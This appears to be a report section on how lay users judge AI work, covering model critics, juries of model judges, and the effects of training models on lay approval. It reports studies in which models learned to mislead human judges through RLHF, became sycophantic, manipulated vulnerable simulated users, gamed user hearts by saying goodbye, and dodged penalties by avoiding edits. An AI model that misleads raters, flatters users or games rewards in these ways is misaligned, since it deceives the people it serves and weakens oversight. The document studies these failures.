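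Many mistakes have simpler causes. Michael and colleagues reviewed the human debates in which the judge chose wrongly. In 46% of them, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence well, and in 38%, the judge had overlooked a clear argument from the honest side. Better debaters might fix the first problem, but a user who is tired of approving things will still overlook arguments.

### Invented faults

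A critic can also make users reject good work. McAleese and colleagues found that critics reporting more problems caught more real bugs but also reported more that did not exist. They trained CriticGPT to make fewer of these false reports, but the rate was still "quite high".

They also ran a critic on answers from ChatGPT's training data, mostly not about code, that a first rater had called flawless. When the critic reported a problem, contractors agreed in 24% of cases that it substantially lowered the quality of the answer. A second rater without a critic gave similarly poor ratings only 6% of the time. Still, about three quarters of the critic's reports did not lead to a much lower rating, though some may have been correct about something minor.

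False alarms become a bigger share of a critic's reports as the first model improves. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a critic reports a serious fault in 90% of wrong outputs and in 30% of right ones. If the first model is right 90% of the time, the critic raises 90 justified alarms and 270 false ones per 1,000 outputs. If the model is right 99% of the time, the critic raises 9 justified alarms and 297 false ones. Unless the critic improves too, a user who investigates a few of its alarms will soon learn to ignore it.

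Another model could criticise the criticisms. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) suggests that this makes judging easier because it moves people's attention from details to more general principles. That might suit users who cannot follow the details, but they can't tell from general principles whether a particular line of code contains a bug.

### Leaving the judgement to other models

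If people often cannot tell a good criticism from a bad one, it may be better to let models decide. On the science questions in Carro and colleagues' study, five commercial models scored between 85% and 93% before reading any debate, far above the 58% that human judges scored after reading one. The comparison favors the models, because half of the human judges were given a false belief at the start and the models were not. Debate did not reliably improve the models' answers. GPT-5.2 rose from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, although that fall could be due to chance.

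For code, *Vibe Coding on Trial* (Ullah and Serwadda, 2026) tested juries of models that accept a database query only if every member approves it. From 15 open models, the study took the six best at writing SQL and tried every possible jury of one to six members on 492 queries. It measured t − f, the share of right queries the jury accepted minus the share of wrong queries it accepted. This is zero for a jury that accepts at random and 1 for a perfect jury.

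The best single judges scored just under 0.4, and some accepted nearly all the right queries but also more than 60% of the wrong ones. Juries of four or five accepted few wrong queries but rejected more right ones. Such a jury may suit a company that can send rejected queries to a programmer. A lay user without a programmer has to ask for another version, even though the rejected query may have been right.

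Adding a second or third judge helped less than one might expect. If three judges each accepted 60% of wrong queries independently, all three would accept only 22% of those queries (0.6³). Yet some of the best juries of two or three still accepted more than half of the wrong queries, which suggests that the judges tended to miss the same errors. Approval from three chatbots may therefore give a lay user much less than three times the evidence of approval from one.

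A judge also has to see the material that would reveal an error. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) describes a system that was asked how much it costs to add a second floor to a house. It replied that the passages it had retrieved did not contain the answer. A judge that saw only this reply found no error in three attempts. When it also saw the passages, it pointed out that one of them gave a price range.

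On a larger set of claims, three judges had a t − f of about 0.13 to 0.17 without the source text and 0.55 to 0.59 with it. The most expensive judge cost at least ten times as much as the cheapest, but paying more did not make up for the missing source. The sales manager might paste the description of the forecast into a second chatbot and ask whether it is right, but without the program and the data, that chatbot can't find the made-up function or an order counted twice. In another part of the study, about a tenth of the source text was enough to find nearly all the errors, but a lay user may not know which part to include.

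Acting on such a judge's reports can make the work worse. In one test, a model had to follow instructions with precise constraints and then revise its answer:

| What the model received before revising | Constraints met |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing (original answer) | 84% |
| Report from a judge that had not seen the task | 70% |
| A bare request to revise | 87% |
| An accurate list of the failures | 90% |

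The damage was nearly as great when the judge saw the user's request but not the constraints.

Finally, the verdict itself may be wrong, and people aren't much better at catching that. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked the verdicts of a panel of three AI agents on teaching videos. They missed 56% of the planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct verdicts. Even when they recognised an error, they often left their own rating unchanged.

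In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) gave people an AI assistant for checking facts. People relied on it too much when it showed its verdict, explanation and confidence, but trusted it more appropriately when it showed only search results and evidence. This approach works for lay users when the evidence is a readable source, but probably less well when it is a page of code.

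### What the user still has to decide

Even a perfect judge of code can check a program only against its own understanding of the request. Ullah and Serwadda counted a query as right if it gave the same results as one written by a person, and they acknowledge that this leaves out nuances of what users intend. In the earlier example of the shop owner's request, every member of a jury might assume that "in March and April" means both months. The jury would approve the program unanimously, but the list would be wrong if the owner meant either month.

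Kumar and colleagues' point about missing material applies here too, because what the owner meant may not be written down anywhere. Another model can flag the two readings of the request with a question about a customer who bought only in March, but only the owner can answer it.

The sales manager faces a similar decision about the forecast. Ordering too many televisions ties up money, and ordering too few loses sales. If one mistake costs the company far more than the other, a forecast that is right on average may not suit it. A critic that doesn't know which mistake costs more could ask the manager, who could answer without knowing what a random forest is.

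## What happens when lay approval is used to train models

Once people have approved or rejected a model's outputs, developers can use those decisions to train it. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which has three stages:

1. People rate the model's outputs, often by choosing the better of two.
2. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict those ratings.
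3. The first model writes new outputs, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely.

When people choose between two outputs, A and B, the reward model usually learns scores r that fit this formula:

P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

The formula gives a 50% chance that people prefer A when the two answers have equal scores, and about 73% when A scores one point higher. It does not include whether A is correct, so the reward model can learn to favour correct answers only if people tend to prefer them.

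Developers also use signals other than lay approval. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers among the things OpenAI considers.

### Correctness, approval and the reward model's score

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) distinguishes between whether an output is correct, whether a person approves of it, and the score it receives in training. The score is normally a prediction of approval, because asking people about every output would be too expensive.

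Suppose a program counts some of a company's orders twice and therefore reports the wrong total. The figures below are invented:

| Answer | Correct? | Raters who approve | Approval the reward model predicts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong total, no explanation | No | 40% | 42% |
| Same wrong total, plus a claim that duplicates were removed | No | 65% | 68% |
| Right total, plus a warning about missing records | Yes | 55% | 52% |

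Training would favour the second answer, which scores 25 points higher than the first in approval and 26 points higher in predicted approval, even though its total is just as wrong. The reward model's predictions are accurate here, each falling within three points of the raters' approval.

The same problem can affect a model's overall approval rate. In the notation used for the false approval rate, people approve a share of outputs equal to

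pt + (1 − p)f

If half of a model's outputs are correct, and people approve 80% of the correct ones and 40% of the incorrect ones, they approve 60% overall. If training raises the share of correct outputs to 75%, approval rises to 70%. Approval also rises to 70% if the share of correct outputs stays the same but people approve 60% of the incorrect ones. A developer who looks only at approval can't tell which of these has happened.

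### An experiment with readers and programmers

Wen and colleagues tested whether RLHF makes wrong answers more convincing. In a reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In a programming task, a model wrote Python programs. A program counted as correct only if it passed all of its tests, of which there were 34 on average.

The reading experiment used two reward models, one trained on people's judgements from the debate study by Khan and colleagues and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare the answers of two models. There were too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model, so the researchers rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests. In a pilot study, they had seen judges rely on two or three simple tests of their own. The judges' verdicts correlated more closely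 with whether a program passed the two easiest tests (0.59) than with whether it was correct (0.49).

The 35 reading judges were mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. They had the passage in front of them and three minutes per question. The ten programming judges were computing students, who had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own examples. All ten had Python experience, so they were not lay users. The researchers also dismissed candidates who performed badly or carelessly in a trial phase.

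| | Reading, debate ratings | Reading, Arena ratings | Programs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Change in approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Judges' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False approval rate | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three settings. The false approval rate rose by 24.1 percentage points on reading questions with the debate ratings and by 18.3 points on programs. These rates cover only tasks that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in the mix of tasks cannot explain the rise. In one setting, the readers ended up doing worse than chance.

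The judges put in at least as much effort on programs written after training, spending slightly longer on them (558 seconds compared with 540), but nine of the ten programming judges made more errors on them. In one case, the judge approved the trained model's program, which passed every test the judge wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The same judge rejected the program written before training, which failed the judge's first test but passed 58.3% of the full set.

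The programs also became harder to read, so judges relied more on their own tests. Lay users depend on such tests from the start, so they may be even easier to mislead this way, but the experiment did not include them.

When Wen and colleagues trained the models on true correctness instead, the share of correct outputs increased and the false approval rate rose much less. This suggests that the flawed reward, rather than reinforcement learning itself, caused the problem.

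### The dispute over the reading experiment

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found serious faults in the reading experiment's code (*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, ICLR Blogposts, 2026). During training, it cut each story to about a tenth of the average story's length. According to GPT-4o, 86–88% of the examples then lacked the information needed to answer the question. The reward model received the question, the two options and the argument, but none of the story except what the argument quoted.

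Under these conditions, the model was unlikely to learn to answer correctly, but it could still learn to sound convincing. When the critics repeated the original training, the trained model chose the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

The researchers then gave both models the full story, switched to a newer model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, while in the original experiment it had stayed at about 50%.

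In one of the critique's own tests, which restored the missing-story faults and kept the other changes, the model learned little, but its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. The missing stories therefore explain why the model failed to learn the task, but not all of the original result. The critique goes too far when it attributes the misleading behaviour in training "entirely" to the missing information.

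Chandna, Fluri and Carroll re-ran only the reading experiment with the Arena ratings, and they used no human judges, so nobody knows how often people would approve the 28% of answers that the repaired model still gets wrong. Suppose the false approval rate rose from 47% to 70%, as in the original experiment, and people approved 80% of correct answers both before and after (an invented figure). The share of approved answers that were wrong would still fall from about 38% to 25%, because the model would make fewer mistakes.

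The critics did not re-run the programming experiment either. They found that the software cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of the programs, which may have encouraged dense code. These faults are less severe than those in the reading task, so the programming result is now the stronger evidence. However, the experiment used a small, old model and a reward based on two easy tests.

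Wen and colleagues replied that they limited the information on purpose, because real evaluators often lack time and context too. They noted that the judges in Khan and colleagues' debates had not read the stories either. They also argued that training software commonly cuts long inputs, and that many companies can't afford to train on very long texts.

This defence works better for the reward model than for the model in training. A lay user who rates an analysis may see only a description of it, much as the reward model received only an argument. But a model that writes a sales program normally has the whole request, so it can learn to do the job properly. Khan and colleagues' judges also had verified quotations. The original paper did not mention the cuts, so its readers could not take them into account.

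### Plans people prefer and plans that help them

*A Good Plan is Hard to Find* (Balepur, Shu and colleagues, 2025) studied the simpler question of whether people's preferences are a good guide to what helps them, before any model is trained on those preferences. The 126 participants, drawn from university courses and online forums, answered 300 maths and trivia questions with the help of plans written by language models. The task required no technical training, so they were closer to lay users than Wen and colleagues' programmers were.

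Each question came with two plans. Participants typically chose the one they expected to help more, but then had to follow one picked at random. The researchers combined accuracy and speed into a single measure of how helpful each plan was, adjusting for the skill of the people who followed it. The table shows how often each method of choosing picked the more helpful plan:

| Who or what chose | Maths | Trivia |
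| --- | --- | --- |
| Participants' majority preference | 52.0% | 55.7% |
| GPT-4o as a judge | 58.7% | 56.3% |
| Six reward models | 51–60% | 51–53% |

Random guessing would score 50%. With 150 questions in each subject, the margin of error is about eight points, so the participants' results are consistent with either guessing or a modest ability to choose well. On average, only about eight or nine people followed each plan, so the researchers must sometimes have labelled the wrong plan as more helpful, which would push all the figures towards 50%.

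People were about as fast and as accurate with a plan they had rejected as with one they had chosen. The fact that different plans suit different people therefore does not fully explain the weak link between preference and usefulness.

In 129 cases, most people preferred the less helpful plan. One question asked how many three-point shots a basketball player averaged per game after scoring 345 points in 15 games, including four free throws and five two-point shots per game. The first plan used totals for all the games. The second divided 345 by 15 to get 23 points per game, then subtracted 4 for free throws and 10 for two-point shots, leaving 9 points, or three shots. Most people preferred the first plan, but only 30% of those who followed it got the right answer on their first try, compared with 100% of those who followed the second.

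People also tended to prefer plans with fewer steps. Simple features such as length and wording explained about 12–14% of the variation in their preferences but almost none in how much the plans helped. A reward model trained on these choices could learn to favour short plans without learning which plans help.

Balepur and colleagues did not train a model on the preferences, so they did not test whether this would happen. Their participants also chose before trying either plan, while chatbot users can rate an answer after acting on it.

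### Models trained on ordinary users' reactions

Paid raters usually follow written guidelines, while ordinary users choose what to rate and when, and mostly don't rate at all. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll stress this difference. They doubt that the reading experiment provides much evidence about training on paid raters' judgements, but accept that training on users' feedback has already produced misleading behaviour in real products.

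The most detailed results from a real product come from Meta. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model to predict when users of the Meta AI chatbot would give a reply a heart, which they did for about 0.1% of replies. They then trained three versions of a chatbot that gave this prediction different weights, and tested each on at least a million prompts from real users:

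| Weight on hearts | Hearts from users | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28% gain means about 1,280 hearts per million replies instead of 1,000. The chatbot became more cheerful and asked about half as many follow-up questions. People often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The version trained with the highest weight on hearts sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to users who had given no sign of leaving.

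The reward model predicted approval very well. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in the rate of hearts. But it was poor at telling factual replies from non-factual ones. In this case, neither the reward model's score nor human approval was a good guide to correctness.

The helpfulness score came from another reward model, trained on the preferences of paid annotators. The table therefore shows a conflict between what users reward and what annotators are likely to prefer. It does not show how many more factual errors the chatbot made.

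In April 2025, an OpenAI update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Because several things changed at once, it is unclear how much of the sycophancy the ratings caused.

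Before OpenAI released the update, users in a small trial liked the new version, but some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI sided with the users and released the update, then began withdrawing it within days. The company would have had little reason to withdraw it if it had relied on user approval alone.

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked at more than 500,000 rated interactions with Anthropic's Claude. A model classified each interaction by its risk of distorting the user's beliefs, values or actions, for example by confirming a conspiracy theory or scripting a message to a partner. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. Serious cases of each type were rare in ordinary use, occurring in fewer than one conversation in a thousand.

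These ratings come only from people who chose to give one, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a more careful answer. The researchers also tested a standard reward model, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, on 360 invented conversations. Selecting answers with it did not make the risky behaviour much more or less common, so the users' ratings seem to encourage that behaviour more than the reward model does.

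Even a small number of easily influenced users might affect training. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024) found that models learned to manipulate vulnerable simulated users even when these made up only 2% of all users. The models behaved properly with everyone else, so a developer who tested them on typical users might not have noticed the manipulation. The study doesn't show how easily a model could identify vulnerable people in real conversations.

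### Ratings given after the consequences

Asking for ratings later might solve part of the problem. In the study of Claude, users who regretted something they had done on its advice gave lower ratings than average, but users who had come to believe something false gave higher ratings than average, presumably because they hadn't noticed. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI admitted in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

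Developers can also train models on users' behavior instead of their ratings. Cursor retrains its coding agent, Composer, on users' responses, releasing a new version as often as every five hours. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the agent's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often and that dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. The published results do not separate users who can read code from those who can't.

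Training on behaviour had side effects too. At one point, Composer asked clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it had not written. The company noticed that Composer was making fewer edits and changed the reward.

The acceptance rate can also rise without users accepting more suggestions. Cursor reports that a new version of Tab, its tool for suggesting code, made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. If the 28% is a relative increase, users accepted almost the same number of suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), and the benefit was that they had fewer bad ones to reject.

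Jackson and colleagues argue that real users are harder to fool than a simulated test because they are trying to get something done. That is true of errors that get in the user's way. A sales manager could rate a forecast once the actual sales figures are in, and that rating would be much better training data than approval given when the forecast was delivered. But a shop owner whose website exposes customers' invoices may keep the faulty code for years, and a system that rewards edits for staying in place would reward that code.
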